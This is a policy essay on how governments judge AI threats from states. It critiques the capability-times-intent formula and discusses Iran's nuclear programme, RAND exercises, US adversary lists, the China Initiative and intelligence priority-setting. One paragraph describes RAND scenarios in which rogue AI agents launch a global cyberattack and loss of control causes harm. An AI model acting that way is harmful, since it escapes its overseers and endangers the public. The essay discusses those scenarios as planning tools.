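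The pairing was already familiar to intelligence officers before Singer turned it into a memorable equation. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, found it in a 1936 book on combat intelligence and in the title of a CIA estimate from November 1950, *Soviet Capabilities and Intentions*. Vandepeer thinks analysts have used the two terms as a framework for decades, without actually multiplying scores and with little examination of the framework's assumptions.

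As the formula spread, its users dropped the words "perception" and "estimated". Greenhough, who worked as a defence analyst, learned it as "threat = capability x intent". Singer's version describes how governments come to feel threatened, and it could be accurate even if their fears were unfounded, while the shorter version looks like a method for measuring danger.

Scoring two imaginary states from 0 to 10 shows how that method works.

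| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 9 | 3 |
| Intent to do harm | 2 | 6 |
| Product | 18 | 18 |
| Sensible response | Ask how it protects its models, and watch for a change of leaders or policy | Strengthen likely targets, limit its access to chips, and watch for better models it could download |

The formula rates the two states as equally threatening, but almost nothing a government should do about Arden would help with Belmar. Restricting Arden's chips might offend a state that meant no harm, while friendly talks about model security would do little to restrain Belmar. An official who saw only the score of 18 would not know which problem the country had.

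The number is also much less certain than it looks. Suppose that Arden's intent could be anything from 1 to 5, because its leaders say little and analysts disagree about them. Its score could then be 9, 18, 27, 36 or 45. If these are equally likely, Arden has a 60% chance of scoring higher than Belmar, a 20% chance of tying and a 20% chance of scoring lower, so the formula hardly helps the analysts rank the two.

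Uncertainty about capability affects the score much less here. If Arden's intent is 2 and its capability is somewhere between 8 and 10, its score is between 16 and 20. Multiplication scales an error in one term by the size of the other, so if Arden's capability is 9, a one-point error in its intent changes the score by 9, while a one-point error in its capability changes it by only 2. The formula is therefore least reliable for powerful states with unclear aims, which are the states a government most needs to assess.

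### Where multiplication goes wrong

A state with a capability of 10 and an intent of 0 gets the same score as a state with no AI. Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence failures whom Vandepeer quotes, accepts this result and writes that the threat is zero if either term is. That may be true today, but the two states could pose very different threats later. If both became hostile and their intent rose to 5, the first state's score would rise from 0 to 50, while the second's would stay at 0. A government that looked only at the original scores would have no reason to prepare for one and not the other.

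Forbidding scores of zero would help a little. Smith's 1956 advice to the CIA, that analysts should call many actions improbable but none impossible, has much the same effect. But the result would depend on the smallest score the agency allows, and the evidence gives no basis for choosing it. With a capability of 10, a minimum intent of 1 gives a threat of 10, and a minimum of 0.1 gives a threat of 1.

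The formula also treats capability and intent as separate, although each can change the other. Leaders may become more ambitious as their models improve, and may build better models because they are ambitious. Analysts add to the problem when they infer intent from capability, as American agencies did with the Soviet Union. Suppose analysts learn of a new data centre and raise a state's capability from 4 to 6. If they also take the data centre as a sign of hostility and raise intent from 2 to 3, they count the same evidence twice, and the score rises from 8 to 18.

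The scores also have no natural units. Nobody can say that a capability of 9 is three times a capability of 3, as nine chips are three times as many as three. The scores show only an order. An agency could score Belmar's capability as 4 or as 2 without changing that order, and Arden would still be far ahead. But at 4, Belmar's product would rise to 24 and it would become the greater threat, while at 2, the product would fall to 12 and Arden would come first. The expected-cost comparison avoids this problem because it multiplies a probability by a loss in dollars, and both have meanings that people can argue about.

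The formula also leaves out harm that no state intends, whether from accident, theft or loss of control. RAND, an American research organisation, has run crisis exercises on this kind of danger. In its *Infinite Potential* series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises with 119 participants in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus started a pandemic, and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. These crises are invented, so they are not evidence of how likely such events are. But if one happened, a score based on the hostility of the country where the AI came from would have given no warning.

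Some analysts have added terms for opportunity and for the victim's vulnerability. Vulnerability is a useful addition for AI because the same model can be harmless to a well-defended hospital and disastrous for a poorly defended one. But each new term needs another arbitrary scale, and multiplying four uncertain scores usually gives a less certain result than multiplying two. The formula is more useful as a reminder to ask about both capability and intent than as a calculation. An agency that reported "capability 9, intent between 1 and 5" would show its readers that it was more certain about capability than about intent.

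### Iran's nuclear programme

Iran's nuclear programme has tested both approaches harder than any AI programme has so far. Enriched uranium is dual-use because it can fuel power stations at low enrichment levels and be used in bombs at high ones. Outsiders could measure much of Iran's progress in enrichment, but they disagreed for two decades about what its leaders meant to do with the uranium.

In 2005 American intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In mid-2007 they had almost finished a new estimate that reached much the same conclusion when new intelligence led them to re-examine it. The version they completed that November is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007).

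| | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons | Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003 but was keeping the option open, and the agencies did not know whether it currently intended to build weapons |
| Capability | Iran was unlikely to make a weapon before the early to middle 2010s | Iran would probably be able to make enough uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015 |

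The agencies had changed their minds about Iran's intent but had barely revised their estimate of its capability. They had high confidence that Iran could eventually produce nuclear weapons if it decided to. They warned that a ten-year forecast was more appropriate for capabilities than for intentions, and that Iran could reverse even a decision to give up nuclear weapons.

The public noticed mainly the opening words, which announced that Iran had halted its weapons programme. A footnote explained that the agencies meant weapon design and secret work on uranium, not the declared civil programme. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, calls this definition very narrow. The United Nations had imposed sanctions on the civil programme, which was still enriching uranium. Making enough uranium for a bomb would take much longer than designing one, so Iran was continuing the slower part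 of the work. President George W. Bush complained that support for new sanctions faded after the agencies' findings became public.

Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, later suggested that the agencies could draw a pie chart of what the government needed to know, with larger slices for more important questions. "Is Iran enriching?" would have had a larger slice than "Is Iran weaponizing?" On this view, the agencies had answered the less important question well and put that answer first.

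The answer was still useful. Intelligence chiefs repeated it until at least early 2012, and Treverton reports that new information tended to confirm it. It also gave policymakers insight into Iran's motives that they could not have gained by counting centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agencies thought Iran had stopped mainly because of international pressure, which meant that its leaders weighed consequences and that more pressure might work. Critics fairly replied that the agencies had taken about four years to detect the halt and might be just as slow to detect a restart.

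JINSA's *The NIE*, an essay by a Washington group that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, contrasts the American approach with Israel's. It claims that the two countries' intelligence officials agreed about the facts, but that Israel considered only what Iran could do, perhaps because a small country has less margin for error. The essay misstates the American estimate by saying the agencies refused to assume that Iran's strategic goals would stay much the same, when they had assumed it.

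Its description of Israel is also too simple. On 13 June 2025, as Israeli aircraft attacked Iran, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and could produce a weapon within a year, perhaps within months. In the same speech, *Operation Rising Lion* (Netanyahu, 2025), he cited decades of Iranian calls for Israel's destruction and said, "When enemies vow to destroy you, believe them." He counted intent but considered it settled, and in Singer's formula a state whose intent is always 10 becomes more threatening only when its capability grows.

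American agencies had told Congress something different in March. According to FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability*, Gabbard testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Jewish Insider reports that she also called Iran's stock of enriched uranium unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons and said Iranians were discussing such weapons more openly. ABC News reports that President Donald Trump later said she was "wrong", although Gabbard maintained that they were saying the same thing.

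Gabbard and Netanyahu agreed that Iran had a great deal of enriched uranium, but they differed over whether Iran had begun to make a weapon from it. Netanyahu said Iran had taken new steps to do so in recent months, though he did not name any in the speech. Iran could have taken some of them in the 11 weeks after Gabbard testified, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. The strikes made it impossible to learn whether Iran would have built a bomb if Israel had waited.

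By March 2026 the positions had reversed. In a transcript published by Senator Jon Ossoff's office, *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*, Gabbard confirmed that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. The United States was by then at war with Iran, in what the White House had described as a campaign against an "imminent nuclear threat". Asked whether the agencies agreed, Gabbard said that Iran still intended to rebuild, and that only the president could decide what was imminent. Ratcliffe called Iran an "immediate threat", according to ABC News (2026), but he cited other conduct, including a missile build-up.

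When Iran has almost no capability to enrich uranium, the formula gives a low nuclear threat however hostile its leaders are. That is reasonable for the next few weeks but not for the next few years, because a government that wants to rebuild will probably try. Bombing can destroy centrifuges but leave the desire to rebuild intact, or strengthen it. Time (2026) reports that after nearly three weeks of war, Gabbard did not think the Iranian regime had collapsed. A single score for today leaves out the effect of present intent on future capability.

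Judging intent would be even harder for an AI programme than for Iran's nuclear programme. Iran needed years to accumulate uranium and would then have had to do separate work on a weapon, so agencies could look for each activity. A state that already has a model able to write attack code may only need to give it different instructions, so there might be no evidence of the kind that changed the American assessment of Iran in 2007.

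### RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise that used a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants advised the US president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Real analysts of Chinese AI lack such evidence of intent. Participants then learned that a leading American company wanted government help because it had passed a test that it claimed showed it had AGI.

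The intelligence reports had showed what China intended, but the participants could not recommend a response until they knew whether the plan could work. The United States might have very little time if AGI was within reach in a year; otherwise, China was about to waste a large sum. The participants therefore had to judge the technical claims implied by the 12-month deadline. They also asked what was holding AI companies back, and whether the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

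The size of the budget would not have settled the matter, because it is less than a third of what four large American technology companies plan to spend in 2026, and money cannot immediately provide chips that China cannot buy or make. Singer's formula, though flawed, shows why the participants turned to capability. If intent is 9, each extra point of capability adds 9 to the threat, so uncertainty about capability now matters most. A government that had reliable test results but no idea of China's plans would want to know about intent instead.

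Participants also disagreed about what the president should do. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about the dangers of the technology were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. They had all received the same reports about Beijing's decision, so their beliefs about what AGI could do probably explain the split better than different readings of that decision.

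The exercise cannot show that China would make such a decision or that AGI is possible within a year, because RAND wrote both the decision and the deadline into the scenario. Girven, who works on the project, describes each exercise as a two-hour session whose goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Six discussions are also too few to show how a president's advisers would behave with real forces and their own careers at stake.

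They also do not show that capability matters more than intent. Participants may have concentrated on capability because the organisers had already told them what China intended. RAND could test this by running the exercise in four versions, pairing a firm or doubtful report of China's decision with experts who either confirm that the programme could succeed or disagree about it. Comparing the recommendations would show how much each kind of uncertainty affects what officials want to do.

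## The case for and against naming particular states

RAND told the participants in its exercise which country to worry about. Real governments have to decide whether their monitoring rules should be country-specific, meaning that they name particular countries, or country-neutral.

A rule that names a state usually reflects a judgement about that state's intent. A government could list states for their AI capability alone, but an American list made that way would start with China and continue with allies such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. The lists the United States uses include none of those allies, and several include Cuba, which has little or no AI industry.

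### The American lists

The Commerce Department keeps a list of "foreign adversaries", which it uses to restrict foreign technology in American networks and products. Under the federal regulation *Determination of foreign adversaries* (eCFR), the commerce secretary lists those who have shown "a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct" harmful to American security. The test is based only on past conduct, so a state's AI capability is not a factor.

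The Justice Department has its own list of "countries of concern" for rules on Americans' sensitive data. eCFR's *Determination of countries of concern* applies the same conduct test but adds a forecast that each country poses a significant risk of exploiting such data. Congress has written other lists into law, including one for American investment abroad and one for federally funded research (both reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the second as *42 U.S.C. § 19237*).

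| What the list is for | Who chooses | Names on it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign technology in the United States | Commerce secretary | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Nicolás Maduro |
| Americans' sensitive data | Attorney general, if the secretaries of state and commerce agree | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela |
| American investment abroad | Congress | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela under Maduro |
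| Federally funded research | Congress, though the secretary of state can add countries | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia |

A name can stay on a list after the reason for listing it has gone. The Commerce Department listed Maduro by name as a Venezuelan politician. The National Law Review reports that the United States seized him on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York for trial, yet he was still on the list in August. The secretary could have removed him by publishing a notice, without consulting anyone outside government, so a slow procedure does not explain the delay.

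The lists can also encourage circular reasoning. The commerce secretary relies partly on the intelligence agencies' threat assessments when choosing adversaries. If Congress then orders the agencies to concentrate on adversaries, their earlier judgements determine where they look for new evidence.

### How Congress applies the names to AI

Congress named particular countries and companies in the defence act for 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the act bars the Defense Department from using AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, or AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It also requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems. The defense secretary can make exceptions for research and counterintelligence, so the department can still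 study the banned models. The act also orders a team to set standards for assessing the performance and security of the department's AI models, without mentioning where the models come from.

In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill that the full House had passed with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. One amendment offered in the House, Moylan's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, covered only China. It proposed that the commerce secretary report every year on the country's advanced AI capabilities and its supply chains for them.

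Naming states in a law can remove the need for evidence of a company's ties to its government. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would treat any enterprise domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as a "foreign instrumentality" under the law against economic espionage. Prosecutors now have to show that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or directs the enterprise. Under the bill, a private Chinese start-up that stole a rival's code for its own profit would count as a foreign instrumentality because it is domiciled in China.

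Other parts of the bill apply regardless of country. One would ban from intelligence systems any AI found to have generated child sexual abuse material, whoever built it. Another would require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the government licensed an export of advanced AI technology to any country, including allies. The assessment would cover the buyer's export controls, its probable use of the technology, and its dealings with countries of proliferation concern, "particularly China", where the committee fears the technology will end up.

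### Rules that name no country

Other governments have relied more on country-neutral rules, although most have also named states, companies or institutions somewhere.

| Government | Country-neutral rule | Where it has named someone |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Under the AI Act of 2024, developers must notify the European Commission of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | In 2023 the Commission singled out Huawei and ZTE as high-risk suppliers of 5G mobile networks |
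| Britain | Under a 2021 law, buyers from any country, including Britain, must report certain deals in 17 sensitive sectors, one of which is AI | In 2025 ministers put Russia and Iran in the stricter tier of a register of foreign influence |
| Netherlands | Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell some advanced chipmaking machines to any country outside the EU | The Dutch intelligence service calls China the greatest threat to the country's economic security |
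| Australia | In 2018 the government warned network operators against 5G suppliers likely to be under a foreign government's orders | In 2025 it ordered DeepSeek off government devices |
| Canada | Since 2024, applicants for federal research grants in sensitive fields, including AI, have had to declare any ties to listed institutions | All the listed institutions are in China, Russia or Iran |

A rule that names no country can still be aimed at one. Australia's 5G warning shut out Huawei and ZTE, and the Dutch licences mainly affect sales to China. Leaving out the name lets a government restrict a trading partner without publicly calling it an enemy, and the government doesn't have to rewrite the rule when another state starts to behave the same way.

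Britain's investment law names no states, and this also seems to affect whom officials examine. In 2022–23 buyers linked to China accounted for about two-fifths of the deals that ministers called in for a full review, and buyers linked to Britain for about a third. A list of hostile states would have missed the British buyers. The drawback is that hundreds of harmless buyers have to report their deals each year.

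### The case for naming

People who favour naming states argue that a government that has stolen technology for 20 years will probably continue, and that an agency that disregarded this would be ignoring its best evidence. A recent example is Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing an American company's AI technology. The news site Legis1 reports that he was convicted on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage is the more serious charge because prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, though they don't have to prove that the government asked for it.

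A state's past conduct predicts some of its future actions better than others. Past thefts are good evidence that a state will steal again, but not that it would cut power to a rival's cities. Agencies would therefore do better to record what a state has done than to give it a general label such as "adversary".

Expertise is a stronger reason to name states. An analyst of Chinese AI needs to know the language and which ministries matter, and needs years of reading official documents to notice when a phrase has changed. Human sources can take even longer to develop. If an agency moved its analysts to whichever country had just passed a certain test score, none of them would acquire this knowledge. Some warning tasks also require naming a state. The Senate committee's bill would create a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which it could hardly do without studying China's army.

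Naming a state can also attract money and staff. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. The former officials wanted more resources to protect AI companies from foreign spies.

Nearly all the leading models are American or Chinese, so an American agency that watches China covers most of the leading foreign models. But this is a weak reason to name China in the rule, because a rule based on test scores would pick out China today with little extra effort, and would also pick out another country if its developers caught up.

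### The September 2026 distillation warning

The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning on 8 September 2026 that put a country's name in its title. It accused "China-based" AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan Ho-him, 2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the activity went back to at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through several routes to gain unauthorised access, in breach of the American developers' terms of use, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk, which they shared among teams of developers.

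The warning supports the argument from past conduct, since it followed similar accusations. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had also made accusations. The accusations are not fully independent, because the government probably relied on the companies' records. The companies also gain if Washington restricts their competitors.

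The evidence about the Chinese state is more limited. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying officials ordered or paid for the work. The warning is therefore a good reason to watch the four companies, but it is weaker evidence of what China's leaders intend.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and a smear, and urged the United States to cooperate on AI instead. Chen and Li (2026) report the commerce ministry's fuller answer in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state newspaper Global Times. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United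 States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

The ministry was right to defend distillation as a technique. The American agencies accept that it is legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The charge of a double standard also has some merit. Johnson, a reporter at CyberScoop, points out that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who say the companies trained models on their work illegally. But the agencies objected to how the Chinese companies got access, which the ministry's general defence of distillation does not address.

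Getting around access limits is conduct, so a government could forbid or monitor it without naming anyone. A rule about any developer that copies a closed model through disguised accounts would cover the same four companies and any American or French company that did the same. The best objection to such a neutral rule is that the harm depends partly on the developer's country. According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, copied abilities could pass into Chinese military and intelligence systems through military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. If so, distillation by a Chinese company is a greater danger to the United States than distillation by a French one. That is a reason to give Chinese cases priority, but the neutral rule would still be the better way to find cases.

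### What a list of names misses

A list of states leaves out groups that are not states. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. It had made the sarin in Japan, a close American ally. A US Senate inquiry later that year found that American intelligence had given the cult almost no attention before the attack. A similar group today could download a capable model in a country that no one had listed.

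Open-weight models also weaken the link between a model and a country. Suppose a Brazilian company adapts one of Alibaba's Qwen models and sells the result under its own name. Regulators enforcing a rule about Chinese AI must either ignore the product or trace its origin through every adaptation, which may be impossible if the company does not disclose which model it used. Testing the security of the product itself would avoid this problem.

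Friendly states spy as well. Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst, gave Israel large quantities of secret documents in the 1980s. In 2013 journalists reported that the United States had monitored the mobile phone of Angela Merkel, the German chancellor. Allies have the same commercial reasons as rivals to want the parameters of a leading model, and they often have better access to the people who work on it. An AI company that screened its staff only for links to listed adversaries would not be looking for an ally's agent.

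The last objection is that when a government names a country, suspicion can fall on everyone who was born there or whose family came from there.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft committed on behalf of Beijing. It had some successes. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation and other companies.

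Many of the cases were quite different. The department never published a full list, so Guo, Aloe and Hao compiled one for MIT Technology Review in December 2021 and found 77 cases.

| In the MIT Technology Review count | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a charge under the Economic Espionage Act | 19 of 77 | 25% |
| Defendants who had pleaded guilty or lost at trial | 40 of 148 | 27% |
| Defendants of Chinese heritage | 130 of 148 | 88% |

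The low share of convictions is partly misleading, because many of the defendants who were not convicted lived abroad or had not yet come to trial. The small number of espionage charges is more informative. Prosecutors had increasingly brought "research integrity" cases, which usually accused an academic of not telling a university or funding agency about links with China. A judge acquitted one of these academics, Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, after a jury had failed to agree on a verdict. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

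The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who headed its national security division, said he had found no sign of bias by prosecutors. But he said that grouping the cases under China's name had helped create the impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to that country, and that scientists were becoming afraid to do research with foreign colleagues. He replaced the initiative with a strategy that still named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as sources of threats but no longer grouped prosecutions under one country's name.

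Part of what went wrong is that when spies are rare, even a fairly accurate screening method can pick out mostly innocent people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 researchers in the United States come from a named country and 50 of them are spies. If investigators screen everyone with a method that picks out 80% of spies and wrongly picks out 1% of innocent people, they will find 40 spies and accuse about 1,000 innocent researchers, so fewer than 4% of their suspects will be guilty.

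Now suppose investigators first look for suspicious conduct, such as hidden payments or copying files from other people's projects, and find it in 500 researchers, including 40 of the spies. The same screening then picks out 32 spies and about five innocent people, so 87% of the suspects are guilty. Investigators miss 18 spies this way, compared with 10 before, but they harm about 1,000 fewer innocent people and have far fewer cases to pursue. Starting with a country's name works poorly because almost everyone it applies to has done nothing wrong.

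### The June 2026 hearing

Congress returned to the argument on 25 June 2026, when the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard from three witnesses. The transcript is titled *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026).

David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued for concentrating on China. He described a "whole-of-society" campaign that combines hacking, human spies, academic partnerships and investment, and said that China's army has first claim on the stolen commercial secrets. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether a particular company or professor works for the state, because the state can use whatever they obtain. Shedd cited an estimate that what China takes is worth $600 billion a year, but he did not explain the calculation.

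Michael Lucci runs State Armor, a group that helps American states pass security laws. He described land purchases near air bases and Huawei equipment around missile silos in Nebraska, and praised states that restrict adversary nations' companies.

John Yang, president of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, accepted that the Chinese government poses a real threat but objected to suspicion based on ancestry. He told the committee that most China Initiative cases had involved mistakes on disclosure forms and no espionage charge. The MIT Technology Review count supports his claim about espionage charges, but not his claim that most cases involved form mistakes, since only about a third were research-integrity cases.

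"We should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer," Yang said, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) in the South China Morning Post. He wanted policies to rest on "specific, articulable evidence of conduct, not ancestry", and restrictions on owning property to depend on signs that a foreign government controls the buyer. He praised a presidential directive that had standardised the disclosure forms for federal research grants, because many researchers had broken the old rules without understanding them.

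Yang and Shedd agreed more than the hearing's title might suggest. Shedd said he wanted more prosecutions based on what people had done, not on profiling. He would also rather teach companies to guard their most valuable secrets than impose many new regulations on them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat, agreed that policy should distinguish the Chinese government from Chinese Americans. The dispute was about how much proof officials should need that a person or company is linked to the Chinese government before treating them as a risk.

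Khanna gave a practical reason for caution when he said that 38% of the top AI researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin. If suspicion drives them away, the United States will lose part of the capability it wants to protect. It will also lose people who can read Chinese research and judge it well, which undermines the argument that naming a country builds expertise.

One exchange showed how a list of states can be used for something far from its original purpose. Khanna asked Lucci about a social media post calling for the government to revoke the citizenship of 1.5 million people who, Lucci said, were born in an American territory and raised in China. Khanna called the statement racist. Lucci rejected that, noting that his wife and children are of Chinese descent, and said he would consider such a measure for "foreign-adversary nations, as defined by the Federal Government".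 The Commerce Department's regulation limits its definition to a set of rules about technology purchases, but Lucci was proposing to use the government's classification of states to decide which individuals could remain American.

### The Pentagon in 2001 and 2018

The US Defense Department has tried planning without named enemies. In the 1990s it sized its forces to fight two regional wars at about the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the model opponents. Its *Quadrennial Defense Review* of September 2001 replaced this with a "capabilities-based" approach. Planners were to think more about how an enemy might fight than about who it would be, because nobody could know which state or group would threaten the United States decades later. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld published the review 19 days after Al-Qaeda, a non-state group, attacked New York and Washington.

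In January 2018, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis published a strategy that again named particular states. It made long-term competition with China and Russia the department's first priority, ahead of terrorism, and listed North Korea and Iran as further threats. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* still justifies its spending by the threat from these four states, which it calls "increasingly aligned".

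The change back does not prove that the 2001 approach had failed, because the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq took most of the department's attention for years and the approach was never properly tested. But it had a weakness, since planners who know how an enemy might fight, but not who it is, cannot work out how many missiles it has, how far away it is, or which allies would help. By 2018 China had built forces designed to keep American ships and aircraft away from its coast, and planning against them required figures for China's forces and for distances in Asia.

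The two documents also covered different periods. The 2001 review dealt with threats that might appear in later decades, and a list of present enemies is a poor guide to those. The 2018 strategy dealt with rivals that already had large forces. AI monitoring has to cover both periods. An agency that must warn of a Chinese cyberattack next month needs experts on China, but one trying to predict who might have a dangerous model in five years should not assume they are on today's list.

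### A friendly state with vast compute and a hostile state with little

The two imaginary states that scored equally on Singer's formula also show where each kind of rule fails. Arden is friendly and now hosts three million advanced AI chips. Belmar is hostile, has 5,000 chips, and trains no important models.

Arden has real counterparts, such as the United Arab Emirates, which announced plans with several American companies in May 2025 for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100 chips, the campus would have enough power for nearly four million of them.

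| Monitoring rule | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Watch every state on the adversary list | Missed | Watched |
| Watch every state with more than 100,000 advanced chips | Watched | Missed |
| Watch every state whose hackers have attacked a hospital or power grid | Missed | Watched after its first known attack |

The adversary list leaves out Arden, even though a hostile company might rent Arden's chips, thieves might copy a model from its servers, or a new government might change sides. The chip count includes Arden but gives analysts no guidance on what to ask about it. The Senate committee's proposed export assessments would give more guidance, because they would cover how well a buyer controls the technology and whom it deals with. They would not be enough on their own, because only an export licence or a new agreement would trigger them, and a state could change sides between those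 events.

Counting chips does not identify Belmar as a threat, because a state needs very little hardware to run a downloaded model. Belmar is on the adversary list, but analysts who study only its laboratories will find nothing alarming. They would learn more by testing each new open-weight model, whoever releases it, to see what Belmar's hackers could do with it. The agency therefore needs to name states like Belmar so that it knows whose intentions to study, but it also needs to test models regardless of their country of origin to learn what those states can do.

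### Tiers and conduct

Since each rule misses something, a government might combine them. It could keep a light watch on every state, assign more analysts to any state that passes a capability threshold or has a record of serious attacks, and reserve its largest teams for states that meet both tests. Arden and Belmar would be in the middle tier, for different reasons, and China would be in the top one. The intelligence agencies would have to record why each state was in its tier, so that they asked about Arden's security and Belmar's targets.

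Politics can still influence which states a government puts in which tier. Britain's register of foreign influence applies to every foreign power, but people who act for a state in the stricter tier must register many more of their activities. When the register opened in July 2025, ministers had put Russia and Iran in that tier and left China out, although Britain's security service, MI5, had publicly warned about Chinese interference. Ministers may have had good reasons, including trade, but anyone who read the tiers as a measure of danger would have misunderstood them. A government that uses tiers for monitoring can reduce this problem by keeping them secret, but it then loses the outside scrutiny that might correct a mistake.

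Rules based on conduct are fairer than rules based on names, because a state or company can avoid them by behaving differently. They are also slow. The agencies' distillation warning came almost two years after the activity began, and an attack on a power grid might be the first conduct that anyone noticed. Conduct rules are therefore better for deciding whom to punish or restrict than for early warning, where a capability threshold is more useful.

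Canada's research policy takes another middle course by naming institutions. A laboratory that works for China's armed forces is a much more precise target than everyone with ties to China, and a government can remove it from the list without making a statement about the whole country. But institutions can change their names or work through partners. Congress tried to address this by covering DeepSeek's "successors" as well as the company.

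Agencies should probably organise their expertise by named country but use country-neutral tests to decide what deserves attention. An agency would keep a permanent China team with the necessary language skills and sources, but it would assess any foreign model that passed a set score on a hacking test, whether the model came from Beijing, Paris or Abu Dhabi. Names should also expire. If every name lapsed after two years unless officials renewed it with recent evidence, the Commerce Department would soon have had to justify still listing Maduro as a foreign adversary while he was in American custody.

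## How monitoring priorities are set

The United States sorts what its intelligence agencies watch into tiers under the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* describes the framework as perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing American intelligence. The ranking is secret, so outsiders cannot see where AI falls in it. But the government has published the rules for making it, and two presidents have issued public orders about AI.

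### Who decides the ranking

President George W. Bush ordered the National Intelligence Priorities Framework in February 2003. According to the NSA's *NIPF* (2003), an article for the agency's staff, the framework contains a matrix that links intelligence issues to places or organisations. One entry might pair chipmaking with China, and another nerve agents with a terrorist group.

The current rules for ranking US intelligence priorities are in the *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a directive that John Ratcliffe signed in January 2021, when he was Director of National Intelligence. The president and the national security adviser choose the top tier of priorities. Cabinet secretaries and agency heads propose subjects for the other tiers. Within each topic, a senior official called an intelligence topic expert settles competing proposals and recommends ranks to the director, and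 only the director can change a rank.

President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on the President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022) required senior officials to update the president's own list of priorities at least every two years. In a crisis, the director could raise any subject to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time.

If the length of the tasks that the best open-weight models can complete keeps doubling every 3.9 months, as Mozilla estimates, it will grow about seventyfold in the two years between updates and nearly triple in 180 days. The crisis power therefore suits AI better than the regular review, but the director can use it only after somebody notices a change.

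### What a rank changes

Agencies label their collection requests and research programmes with codes from the framework, so the people who run satellites or listening posts can see how important each request is. If a satellite can photograph 100 sites a day and agencies ask for 160, the 60 lowest-ranked requests will probably have to wait. If suspected data centres rank low, an analyst might wait months for a picture of one.

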